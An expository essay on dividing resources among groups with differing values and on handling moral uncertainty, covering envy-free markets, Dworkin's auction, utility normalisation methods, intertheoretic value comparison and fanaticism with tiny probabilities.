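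Weller's proof assigns each party *i* a number *d*ᵢ and gives each crumb to the party whose value for it, divided by that party's number, is highest. Raising a party's number shrinks its piece. A fixed-point theorem shows that the numbers can be chosen so that each *d*ᵢ equals, up to a common factor, *v*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ), the value party *i* places on its whole piece *X*ᵢ. Then, for every crumb in party *j*'s piece, party *i*'s value divided by *v*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ) is at most party *j*'s value divided by *v*ⱼ(*X*ⱼ). Adding up the crumbs in *j*'s piece gives *v*ᵢ(*X*ⱼ)/*v*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ) ≤ 1, so party *i* does not envy party *j*.

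Weller's theorem guarantees that a division exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. For a cake made of uniform regions, a computer can find one by maximising the product. The pieces in Weller's division may also consist of many disconnected parts. If each party must receive a single connected piece, market-clearing prices may not exist, even with two parties.

### Equal money as a standard of fairness

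Duncan Foley proposed freedom from envy as a test of equity in 1967. Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, called a distribution fair if it is both envy-free and efficient. Equal budgets in a market lead to a distribution that meets both conditions. It is envy-free because two people with the same money, facing the same prices, could each have bought what the other has but chose something else.

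A market with assigned budgets justifies Preservation's portion to its members better than the product does. They faced the same prices as everyone else, and their portion is poor value only because other groups wanted the same things. They would do better under the batch method because of where the cuts happened to fall.

Varian's argument is about people with equal claims, so it supports budgets of 50, 30 and 20 if the groups have 50, 30 and 20 members with one token each. If Expansion has 50 tokens because its founders were rich, equal prices don't correct that, and Home can still object to the size of its budget.

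### Where the market goes wrong

With few buyers, a group can move prices by misreporting its values. Suppose only Expansion and Home take part, with 50 tokens each. If both report honestly, each region costs 50 tokens. Home gets Near, worth 80 points to it, and Expansion gets Far, worth 90. If Home instead claims to value Near at 11 and Far at 89, these become the prices, because Home is the only group willing to buy both regions. Home buys all of Near for 11 tokens and spends the other 39 on 44 per cent of Far. The real value of Home's share rises to 88.8 points, while Expansion's falls to 50.6.

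With Preservation in the market, the groups have almost no incentive to lie. If the other two groups are honest, neither Expansion nor Home can gain by lying, because Preservation will buy Near at 40 or the other region at 60, which keeps the prices there. Preservation can gain one-twentieth of a point by reporting that it values Near at 38.7 instead of 40. A market with many buyers whose values vary widely should be hard to manipulate for a similar reason. In any market of this kind, an honest group can still afford its share of every region, so it keeps the guarantee it has in cake-cutting.

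Markets can also fail when goods are indivisible, because there may be no price at which supply matches demand. If two groups with equal budgets want only Mars, both can afford it at any price up to their budget, and neither can above that. Xu and colleagues report that with indivisible goods, even deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard for three buyers with linear values, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Eric Budish's approximate version allows small differences in budgets and small mismatches between supply and demand. A slightly richer group could then buy Mars, though the other group might not consider the difference small.

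The efficiency argument also assumes that each group cares only about its own portion. The price Home pays for Near reflects what other buyers would pay to own it, but not any loss to Preservation from seeing it mined. Xu and colleagues analyse buyers who value a good less when others hold much of it. They multiply the ordinary value of each buyer's portion by the buyer's fraction of the total, raised to a power α. With one good and *n* identical buyers, the market divides the good equally, and total value is 1/*n*^α of what it would be if one buyer had everything. For three buyers and α = 1, the market loses two-thirds of the possible total. Adding values is reasonable here because the buyers are identical. The result shows that prices cannot be relied on for efficiency when groups value dominance, though it is hardly a reason to give one group everything.

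Mazor's proposal to divide property rights instead of land could help with the mining case. But if several groups want the same moon protected, each would prefer another to pay. Suppose Expansion, Home and Preservation would each gain 25 points from a common reserve that takes up 30 per cent of each region. Expansion would lose more than 40 points by paying for the reserve alone, Home would lose all 60, and Preservation could not afford it. If they paid in proportion to their budgets, they would lose 22.5, 18 and 6 points respectively, so each would gain overall. They need an agreement to pay together, as do groups that want moral public goods, which are outcomes that many views value wherever they occur.

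### Dworkin's auction

Ronald Dworkin made the best-known philosophical case for assigned budgets in 1981. He imagined shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island who receive equal numbers of clamshells and bid for everything on it. As *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* summarises the procedure, the auctioneer keeps dividing the lots until the market clears and nobody wants to run the auction again. At that point, no survivor prefers another's bundle to their own.

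Dworkin's auction gives everyone the same money rather than trying to make everyone equally satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) explains that the problem with equal satisfaction is expensive tastes, since people who need oysters and fine wine to be content would receive more than people with modest wants. In the auction, people pay for their own tastes. According to Pomona College's course notes *Dworkin on Equality*, what is new is Dworkin's claim that an equal share of resources has no meaning apart from market exchange.

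Applied to value systems, this means that Preservation should accept its 20 points because the land it values is in high demand. Its members may not be persuaded, since they regard their view as a moral conviction, and nobody thinks a conviction is less likely to be true because other people want the same land. Dworkin could reply that Home's members have convictions too, and that compensating Preservation would require taking resources from them.

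Heath (2004), in *Dworkin's auction*, argues that Dworkin misunderstood the mechanism. Heath says that the auction has no conceptual link to freedom from envy, and that the result needs conditions so idealised that equality creates no presumption in favour of markets. The three-view example supports both criticisms. The batch method eliminates envy without an auction, and the market's good properties fail once Preservation's values depend on what happens on moons that other views own. Heath's objection still allows assigned budgets as one fair procedure among several, which is a weaker claim than Dworkin's.

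Other criticisms concern inequalities that equal budgets can leave in place. Dworkin refused to auction people's labour, partly because talented people would have to bid so much for their own time that the auction would enslave them. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) disputes this and argues that Dworkin's departure from the envy test allows an unjustified inequality between the talented and the untalented. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Egalitarianism* (2002), adds that a person with severe disabilities must spend much of an equal budget on devices and help, and that the value of money depends on what is for sale. For example, if miners have already worked every moon that Preservation wanted to protect, its 20 tokens can buy little that it values.

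## Normalising utilities by their spread

A rule that adds utilities together, such as maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), needs every view's utilities to be in the same unit. Cake-cutting and My Favourite Theory need no exchange rate between views, and the market divided Near and Far without one between the groups' points.

Suppose a mediator ranks each option *x* by the share-weighted sum

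*w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*).

The zero and the unit of Home's scale are arbitrary. Moving the zero changes every option's total by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. But multiplying Home's utilities by a positive number *k* has the same effect as multiplying its share by *k*, so a share of 30 per cent could give Home any amount of influence until someone fixes the unit.

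*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) restates a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955: if individuals and society all obey the axioms of expected utility, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the weights depend on the scale chosen to represent each person's utility, so the theorem doesn't determine which unit to use.

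The mediator could use rankings instead of adding up utilities, but this would discard some useful information. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, one theory gives options A, B and C the values 10, 9 and 0, and another gives them 0, 90 and 100. Under the Borda rule, an option scores one point for every option ranked below it. If the theories are equally likely, all three options tie, although B is nearly the best on both. If the mediator instead rescales both theories to run from 0 to 10 and adds the values, B scores 18 and the others score 10 each.

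### Three ways to set the unit

Normalisation rescales the utilities of different theories so that they can be added. Some philosophers compare theories by looking for cases where the theories agree about what is at stake. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, study methods that use only the utilities each theory assigns to the options.

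Range normalisation sets every view's worst option at 0 and its best at 1:

*ũ*ᵢ(*x*) = (*u*ᵢ(*x*) − min *u*ᵢ)/(max *u*ᵢ − min *u*ᵢ).

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed this rescaling for moral theories in 2000 as the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. Economists apply the same method to people, and call the rule of adding up the rescaled utilities relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens showed in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999) that only this rule satisfies a weakened version of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice.

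Karni and Weymark explain the rescaled numbers with lotteries. Home would be indifferent between Near for certain and an 80 per cent chance of everything, so Near has a utility of 0.8 for Home. They also require society to be indifferent when two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and nobody else has a preference. They acknowledge that measuring strength this way is a normative judgement, since it treats people as equally capable of wellbeing even if they are not.

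Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, divides each person's utility by the most that person could get from owning all the goods. In the three-view example, each group could get 100 points from owning everything, so all three get the same weight before the mediator applies their shares. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that writers have proposed the 0–1 scale many times and criticised it almost as often.

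Mean-to-maximum normalisation divides by the gap between a view's average option and its best:

*ũ*ᵢ(*x*) = *u*ᵢ(*x*)/(max *u*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ),

where *μ*ᵢ is the mean of *u*ᵢ over the options. Andrew Sepielli suggested it mainly to show that Lockhart's choice was arbitrary. Amartya Sen had made a similar complaint about the 0–1 scale in 1970, and his alternative amounts to equalising the gap between the mean and the minimum. Stuart Armstrong, in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, finds the mean-to-maximum gap the most appealing, because the job of an agent with a single utility function is to move the outcome from random to best.

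Variance normalisation divides by the standard deviation *σ*ᵢ, which measures how widely a view's values spread around their mean:

*ũ*ᵢ(*x*) = (*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *μ*ᵢ)/*σ*ᵢ, where *σ*ᵢ² = Σ *m*(*x*)(*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *μ*ᵢ)².

Here *m*(*x*) is the weight of option *x*, and the weights add up to 1. Statisticians call the result a z-score and use it to compare quantities measured in different units, such as height and income.

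All three methods require a list of options. A narrow version uses only the options in the current decision, as Lockhart's did, while a broad version uses all the options the decision-maker might ever face.

### The argument from equal say

Sen and Sepielli thought that any choice among these methods would be arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that a good method should give theories "equal say", so that two theories with equal credence have equal influence over decisions. They use total and average utilitarianism to show that the choice of unit can determine which theory prevails. Average utilitarianism values the average level of wellbeing. If the two theories are scaled to have equal stakes in a world of one person, total utilitarianism decides almost every real choice that affects population size, whereas average utilitarianism does if the scaling is done in a world of 10¹⁰⁰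 people.

Mean-to-maximum normalisation fails this standard. Suppose one theory values nine options at 10 and one at 0, and its mirror image values nine at 0 and one at 10. The gap between mean and maximum is 1 for the first theory and 9 for the second, so after rescaling, the first has nine times as much influence. Normalising by the gap between mean and minimum reverses the bias. Normalising by range or variance treats the two theories alike.

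The case against normalising by range uses the example of Sophie. She has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory whose value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory that sorts nearly all acts into permissible and forbidden. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Under the broad range method, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only one in a hundred million, because a hundred-millionth of ten billion lives is still 100 lives.

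Lockhart's own rule is narrow, so the example does not count against it. If Sophie can only lie or tell the truth, his rule gives each theory a range of 1 within that choice, and lying wins by 0.99 to 0.01.

The broad variance method does not guarantee that Sophie may lie to save her family, either. Suppose absolutism forbids half of all options, the proportion at which a single lie counts least. A lie then lowers absolutism's utility by two standard deviations, or 0.02 after multiplying by her credence in it. For lying to win, five lives must equal more than about 0.02 standard deviations on the utilitarian theory, so that theory's standard deviation must be below about 250 lives. But if even one option in a million reaches each of the ten-billion-life limits, the standard deviation is at least 14 million lives. Such options would have to be rarer than about one in three quadrillion before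 Sophie could lie. Variance normalisation shifts influence in the direction Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want, but whether it shifts enough depends on how common extreme options are.

Besides examples, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two formal arguments. One starts from a theory that values all options equally and so never affects a decision. With two options, they plot each theory as a point whose coordinates are the values it gives to A and B. Indifferent theories lie on the diagonal, and a theory's influence is its distance from that line. A theory that gives A and B the values −4 and 1 lies five times as far from the diagonal as one that gives them 3 and 4. With any number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's values, so theories at equal distances have equal variances.

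The result depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance is the largest difference on any single option, the same reasoning supports range normalisation. If it is the sum of the absolute differences, the reasoning supports equalising the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that the straight-line measure "is not obviously correct for this space". The argument rules out the mean-to-maximum method but not Lockhart's.

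The other argument borrows the idea of voting power. Suppose someone doesn't know how her credence will be distributed among theories, and then adds a tiny amount, *p*, to her credence in theory *T*. The extra credence changes a choice between A and B only if the other theories are almost balanced. The chance of that is roughly proportional to *p* times the size of the gap *T*(A) − *T*(B). When the choice does change, *T* gains the amount of the gap. Its expected gain is therefore proportional to

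*p*(*T*(A) − *T*(B))².

The squared gap in utility between two options, averaged over all pairs, is twice the variance. Theories with equal variance therefore gain equally from a small increase in credence. If only the chance of changing the decision matters, and not how much the theory gains, the same derivation leads to equalising the average absolute gap instead.

The derivation assumes that, before the theories are known, every option is equally likely to come out best. It also measures each theory's gain in the units that the normalisation is supposed to set. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require the units to be the same in both uses, and only variance meets this requirement. They conclude "tentatively" that variance is best because both arguments support it under the assumptions they find most natural. This is a reasonable case for using variance as a default, but someone who prefers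 another measure of distance or influence has no reason to abandon range normalisation.

### Equal say and an empty portion

The three groups' points already run from 0 to 100, so range normalisation divides them all by 100. The foundation director maximised the resulting share-weighted sum when she assumed that a point was worth the same on every view.

Variance normalisation needs a list of options. Each of the two regions could go whole to any of the three groups, which makes nine options. If all nine have equal weight, each group receives a given region in a third of them, and a group that gives the regions *a* and *b* points has a standard deviation of

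√(2(*a*² + *b*²)/9).

The table shows what each group's claim to a region adds to the sum under each method.

| View | Standard deviation | Near, by range | Far, by range | Near, by variance | Far, by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 42.7 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 1.05 |
| Home | 38.9 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Preservation | 34.0 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Under both methods, Home has the highest figure for Near and Expansion has the highest for Far, so the values are again 90, 80 and 0. The mean-to-maximum method gives the same division, because every group's average over the nine options is 33.3.

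Variance normalisation helps Preservation a little. Its values are the most evenly spread between the regions, so its standard deviation is the smallest and each of its points counts for more. But if the other two groups kept their shares in the ratio 5 to 3, Preservation would still need a share of about 40 per cent to receive anything, compared with 43 per cent under range normalisation. At that threshold, its allocation would jump from nothing to all of Near.

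Preservation can have equal say and still get nothing because equal say holds on average, over many possible rivals and decisions. A view with 20 per cent of the weight should sometimes get its way, mostly in choices that matter more to it than to others. Preservation could win a third region if it valued that region much more than the other groups did, but with only Near and Far, it is outbid for both. Jane may accept this if she faces many decisions and cares about how they turn out overall. But three communities that divide everything once have no later decisions in which Preservation could recover its loss.

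A mediator who wants both a high sum and a guaranteed share has to add the guarantee as a separate rule. Suppose each group must receive at least its share of the total by its own valuation. The mediator can give Preservation 20 points with the smallest loss in the weighted sum by transferring half of Near from Home. The three groups then have 90, 40 and 20 points, and the weighted sum of range-normalised utilities falls from 0.69 to 0.61.

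### Which options count

Range normalisation depends only on a view's best and worst options, even if nobody would choose them. Suppose the groups could also start a war that Expansion considers 900 points worse than receiving nothing, while the other two consider it no worse than receiving nothing. Expansion's range grows from 100 to 1,000 points, and its figure for Far falls from 0.45 to 0.045. Far now goes to Preservation, whose figure is 0.12, and Expansion gets nothing. A group can therefore lose influence simply because it dreads one of the options. Armstrong also worries that using the worst outcome to set the scale invites extortion.

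The war changes how the mediator ranks two other options, although no group has changed its mind about them. This violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that society's ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens argue that any method that measures strength of preference must violate it, because a preference for A over B can look strong or weak only by comparison with other options. Armstrong adds that every efficient way of normalising and adding utilities violates the requirement unless it lets one view dictate. The objection therefore applies to Lockhart's critics as much as to Lockhart.

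Variance normalisation also depends on how many times an option is listed. MacAskill and colleagues describe one theory that gives four options the values 18, 16, 6 and 0, and another that gives them 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both have a variance of 54. Splitting the last option into two morally identical versions raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory loses influence to the first. Such a split does not affect range normalisation.

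They reply that each option should have a weight, and that dividing an option should also divide its weight. If each of the four options has a weight of one-quarter, the two versions of the last one get one-eighth each, and both variances stay at 54. The weights also allow the method to handle infinitely many options, and many theories that have no best or worst option.

But somebody must choose the weights, and that choice can decide the outcome. Suppose the mediator in the three-view example thinks Preservation is unlikely to acquire territory. She replaces the equal weights with ones that give each region a 49 per cent chance of going to Expansion, 49 per cent to Home and 2 per cent to Preservation. Under these weights Preservation gets nothing in nearly every case, so its standard deviation falls from 34 to about 10, while those of the other two views rise slightly. Its figure for Near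 becomes 0.79, compared with Home's 0.58, and its figure for Far becomes 1.19, compared with Expansion's 0.99. Preservation therefore gets both regions, although its share is only 20 per cent.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's fundamental prior, meaning the probabilities she would give to options before learning anything about the world. These do not change as she gains experience, so the theories' relative scales stay fixed. Communities have no shared prior, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that anyone combining the preferences of people with different beliefs already needs to settle on one set of probabilities. This is true, but if the choice of probabilities can transfer both regions to the smallest group, the three groups would have as much reason to fight over that choice as over their shares.

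### One decision or all of them

MacAskill and Ord co-wrote both the article on statistical normalisation and the book *Moral Uncertainty*, which were published in the same year. They favour the broad-scope version in the article but tentatively favour the narrow-scope version in the book.

One argument for the broad version is that narrow methods can make a person's choices cyclic. Suppose she has credence 0.4 in a theory that ranks C above B above A, 0.3 in one that ranks A above C above B, and 0.3 in one that ranks B above A above C. When she has only two options, every narrow method gives each theory's preferred option the same advantage, so she chooses the option preferred by theories with more total credence. She therefore chooses B over A by 0.7 to 0.3, C over B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A over C by 0.6 to 0.4.

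Narrow methods also ignore how much a decision matters to each theory. Whether to tell a harmless lie may be trivial for a utilitarian and serious for a Kantian, but a narrow method treats the stakes as equal for both. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider this the more important problem.

In the book, MacAskill and colleagues answer that if two theories are incomparable, no decision can have higher stakes for one than for the other. They grant that circular choices might be a good reason to prefer the broad version, but they doubt the usual argument that such choices let others drain a person's money through a series of trades. Their main practical objection is that nobody can use a broad method. Jane can list the charities in front of her, but she doesn't know where funding a soup kitchen falls among all the acts she might ever consider. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this difficulty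 because they want to identify the right choice, even if people cannot easily work it out.

### How the methods compare

Armstrong worked on these methods with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, and says they found none clearly superior in every way. He compares five, including one that equalises the average absolute difference between options.

| Method | Treats mirror-image views alike | Unaffected by duplicate options | Unaffected by irrelevant facts |
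|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean to maximum | No | No | Yes |
| Minimum to mean | No | No | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |
| Mean difference | Yes | No | No |

An example illustrates the last column. Suppose one view has something at stake only if an asteroid contains water, and another only if it is dry. The two cases are equally likely, and a policy specifies what to do in each. Someone then points out that if the asteroid is dry, the light from a distant star may turn out slightly red or slightly blue. If policies can now specify a different act for each colour, there are more policies, and the second view's results average out over two acts. Its standard deviation falls by a factor of √2, so its influence rises by 41 per cent, even though both views agree that the star is irrelevant.

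Armstrong calls this a big worry because nobody can leave the irrelevant facts out of the calculation. One could give weight only to policies that ignore the star, but that requires a complete list of what is irrelevant. He finds it striking that the range method, which he calls the "dumbest" of the five, has all the good properties in his table. It still has the defects seen in Sophie's case and the war example, which he doesn't test for.

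A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests giving one dollar the same value under every theory, so that remote possibilities cannot determine the scale. In the three-view example, the equivalent of a dollar is a small share of both regions. One per cent of both is worth one point to every group, so the division is the same as when normalising by the range. The commenter later noticed that the method can fail when returns diminish. If a theory receives less money, each further dollar is worth more under that theory, so normalisation reduces its weight and it receives even less. A theory with logarithmic returns can end up with nothing this way.

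Armstrong's 2019 post *Best utility normalisation method to date?* replaces the average option with a random dictator, a lottery that picks one view to choose the outcome, with probability equal to the credence in that view. Each view's scale is the gap between its best outcome and its expected result under the lottery. Duplicate options no longer affect the scale, and neither does the war, because no dictator would start it.

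This version instead gives too much weight to popular or similar views. Expansion's expected score from the lottery is 50 points, so its gap is 50, while Preservation's expected score is 20, so its gap is 80. Dividing each share by its gap gives Expansion four times Preservation's weight per point, although its share is only two and a half times as large. Armstrong notes that the same double counting occurs when nine views roughly agree and a tenth does not. With the range or variance methods, two identical views with half the weight each have exactly the same influence as one view with the full weight, because each view's scale doesn't depend on the others.

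In a comment on that post, Wei Dai raises a problem about learning. Suppose someone sets the scales before she knows how large the universe is. Total utilitarianism has more at stake in a larger universe, but its scale is already fixed, so nearly all her effort will go to it if the universe turns out larger than she expected, and almost none if it turns out smaller. Armstrong suggests setting a separate scale for each possible size, but this changes the expected values that the method was meant to compare.

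### Reporting false values

Adding normalised utilities also gives communities an incentive to lie. If Expansion claims to value Near at 49 points and Far at 51, its range-normalised figures become 0.245 and 0.255. Its figure for Near is then higher than Home's 0.24, so Expansion takes both regions and gets 100 points instead of 90. The same lie works under variance normalisation. Home gets nothing despite reporting honestly, whereas in cake-cutting or the market an honest group always keeps at least its share.

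Lying is a problem for communities but not for Jane. Armstrong reports a result by Cotton-Barratt that variance normalisation resists some strategic distortion if a party does not know the others' values, though Armstrong admits he did not fully understand the result. The three groups have probably argued with one another for years, so they are unlikely to be ignorant of one another's values.

Bargaining does not remove the incentive to misreport utilities. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) studied two people who divide goods by a bargaining formula and can lie about their utilities. He found that, for a class of formulas that includes the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, strategic reports can lead to the same division as a market in which both people have equal budgets and trade on their true utilities. Neither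 person can then do better by changing only their own report.

Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* extends the result to any number of people who add range-normalised utilities. Under some further conditions, equal-budget market divisions are the only stable results in which nobody randomises their report. Communities with equal claims that report strategically under relative utilitarianism may therefore end up with the division that Fisher's market would have produced from truthful reports.

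## Comparing values by content, and views with enormous stakes

Range and variance normalisation use only the numbers that a theory assigns to its options, whatever the theory is about. MacAskill and colleagues think this leaves out something important, and illustrate it with two forms of utilitarianism. The first counts only human welfare. The second treats human welfare the same way but also counts animals, each at half the value of a human.

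| World | Humans only | Humans and animals | Humans and animals, after range normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans, 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

If a person comes to believe that animals count, we would naturally say that she sees more value in the world and values humans as much as before. Range normalisation instead implies that she now values a human at a fifth of what she used to, although none of the arguments that persuaded her were about humans.

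### Fixing the unit on a shared case

The alternative is to look for a case in which the same amount is at stake according to two theories, and use it to set a common unit. The philosophers Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli both proposed this, but it is hard to say which cases qualify. In Sepielli's early version, two theories share a unit over some options if both give the same ratios between the options' differences in value.

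MacAskill and colleagues test this on utilitarianism and a form of prioritarianism that values a life at the square root of its length. Suppose two people of the same age will each live nine more years if saved. On each theory, saving the second person adds as much value as saving the first, so Sepielli's condition holds and saving one person should be worth the same on both theories.

| Age now | Utilitarian gain per person | Prioritarian gain per person | Utilitarian units per prioritarian unit |
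|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 − 16 = 9 | √25 − √16 = 1 | 9 |
| 64 | 73 − 64 = 9 | √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 | about 16.5 |

(MacAskill and colleagues round the last figure to 18.) The two exchange rates contradict each other, and Sepielli later gave up the proposal.

The same thing happens in the three-view example. The director could assume that the views agree about the value of Near, or that they agree about the value of Far, and then maximise expected choiceworthiness.

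| Region the views agree about | Value of one Expansion point | Near goes to | Far goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 8 Home points | Expansion | Expansion |
| Far | 0.22 Home points | Home | Expansion |

The two rates differ by a factor of 36, and Home's whole portion depends on which one the director picks.

Christian Tarsney suggests that theories share categories of reasons instead of particular cases, so that beauty, for example, counts equally on every theory that values it. This can also produce circular comparisons. Suppose one theory values pleasure and knowledge equally, a second values knowledge and beauty equally, and a third values beauty twice as much as pleasure. A unit of pleasure is then worth one of knowledge, which is worth one of beauty, which is worth two of pleasure. Tarsney replies that a person with these credences needs some belief that explains why pleasure is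 worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues object that this requires her to have the beliefs about comparison that a sceptic says she need not have.

### The sceptics

MacAskill and colleagues list Gracely, Gustafsson and Torpman among the philosophers who think that differences in value are never comparable across theories. The most general argument for this view is that a theory's unit of value is arbitrary. If a theory ranks A as far above B as B is above C, this means that B for certain is as good as an even chance of A or C. Multiplying all the theory's values by ten leaves every such judgement unchanged. So if a theory is nothing more than its ranking of gambles, nothing about it fixes the size of its unit. Someone who accepts this argument could still follow My Favourite Theory.

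Brian Hedden argues that even comparisons that look natural have absurd results. He imagines a policy that raises the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halves average happiness. If average happiness starts at 1, the total rises from 6 billion to 12 billion while the average falls by 0.5. With one unit of total happiness set equal to one unit of average happiness, a person with credence *p* in average utilitarianism should reject the policy only if

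0.5*p* > 6,000,000,000(1 − *p*),

which requires *p* to be above 99.9999999916 per cent. Choosing another unit only changes how large the population increase must be before total utilitarianism dominates.

MacAskill and colleagues answer that hard cases show only that some comparisons fail. People make others easily, as when someone says she used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now finds it outrageous. They also deny that swamping, in which one theory overwhelms another, counts against a comparison. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That possibility dominated the expected-value calculation until physicists had checked it, but nobody concluded that the end of the world would be less bad if Teller was right.

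The reply works against Hedden only if there is a fact about how much each theory has at stake. There plainly was such a fact in Teller's case, because everyone valued the planet on the same scale. According to the arbitrary-unit argument, there is no such fact about moral theories.

### Same ranking, higher stakes

MacAskill and colleagues respond to that argument by describing pairs of theories that rank all gambles alike but differ in how much is at stake. One theory is an amplified version of another if its values are *ku* + *c*, where *u* gives the other theory's values and *k* is greater than 1. By the definition of an interval scale, the two functions represent the same ranking, so a sceptic would count the two theories as one.

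In their example, a woman thinks that her relationships give extra value to the welfare of her family and friends, but then decides that everyone's welfare counts equally. She could have reached this view in two ways. She might conclude that relationships never add value, so her family matters less than she thought, and she may fittingly feel disappointed. Or she might conclude that she stands in a morally important relationship to everybody, so strangers matter more than she thought, and she may feel newly connected to people she has never met.

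The difference would also affect her decisions. Suppose her family used to count for 10 and strangers for 1, and she now has 20 per cent credence in equal concern and 80 per cent in a theory on which breaking a certain promise is wrong by 2 units. Breaking it would help one stranger. On the first version of equal concern, the benefit contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which is less than the 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 against breaking the promise, so she should keep it. On the second version, the benefit contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2, so she should break it.

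MacAskill and colleagues draw on a debate about physical quantities to explain how such theories can differ. If the mass of everything in the universe doubled, every ratio between masses would stay the same. On one view, nothing would have changed, because mass consists in relations between objects. On the other, which they prefer, each object has its mass as an intrinsic property, so the doubled universe would be different. They propose that options likewise have intrinsic amounts of choiceworthiness, which form a universal scale on which every theory has a place.

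The proposal defines what would make a comparison true but gives no way to measure it. MacAskill and colleagues admit this and recommend spreading one's credence over the differently amplified versions of each theory, guided by intuition and argument. For instance, they think one should clearly give far more credence to a version of prioritarianism that values a year of healthy life about as highly as utilitarianism does than to one that values it a million times as highly.

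Giving far more credence to the first version may not be enough. If a person gives 99.9 per cent of her credence in prioritarianism to the first version and 0.1 per cent to the second, the average scale is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000,000, or about 1,001, so the version she finds almost incredible multiplies the theory's influence about a thousandfold.

### How a tiny credence takes over

Fanaticism means letting a view with tiny credence decide a choice because the stakes are enormous on that view. Suppose the foundation director gives 0.1 per cent credence to a fourth view, on which Far is worth 100 million points, a million times the combined worth of both regions on any other view. Its claim to Far is 0.001 × 100,000,000 = 100,000, compared with Expansion's 0.5 × 90 = 45. Far would therefore go to the fourth view unless her credence in it fell below about one in two million. Near would go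 to it as well if Near were worth more than about 24,000 points on that view.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that enormous stakes cause trouble even for theories that don't maximise expected value. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by a tenth of a per cent. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works less than once in 10²¹ times, and she dies that night.

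Any theory of the value of gambles must respond in one of three ways.

- It can be reckless. For any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the long shot better.
- It can be timid. At some point, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- It can be intransitive, so that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

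If a theory is not timid, the devil can always find another swap that is an improvement, and he can bring the probability as low as he likes in a finite number of swaps. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless. For someone who maximises expected value, being reckless is the same as placing no upper limit on value.

### What each way out costs

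The director could accept the result and give Far to the fourth view. But recklessness seems mad, and it also conflicts with principles that are hard to give up. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Someone who maximises expected value would trade any prize she won for another ticket, even though the new ticket is no better than her first. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for reckless theories that do not use expected values.

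Another response is to cap the amount of value possible under any view. This is timid, and caps have odd effects in ordinary cases. Suppose ten billion years of happy life is very close to the cap. One coin toss offers those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another offers 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Under the cap, the first bet is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years. If the cap applies to the universe as a whole, the value of helping people here also depends on how well life went in distant galaxies long ago.

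Ignoring very small probabilities is a further form of timidity. In the most careful version that Beckstead and Thomas consider, creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just under the threshold is no better than creating one such life with a probability just over it. Rejecting transitivity avoids these results, but the dying person could then accept every swap as an improvement and still wish she had her first ticket back.

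Being nearly certain that value has a cap would not keep the director from being reckless. Beckstead and Thomas argue that people who handle uncertainty about value by maximising expected utility become reckless if they give any credence at all to a reckless theory. She therefore has to apply a cap to every view she takes seriously, including views whose supporters reject it.

Normalising works better in this case. If the fourth view's values run from 0 to 100 like the others, its claim to Far shrinks to 0.1. But then no view can have more at stake than another, which rules out the natural comparison between the two forms of utilitarianism. Normalising also doesn't always prevent fanaticism, since the broad range method let a view with 1 per cent credence forbid Sophie's lie.

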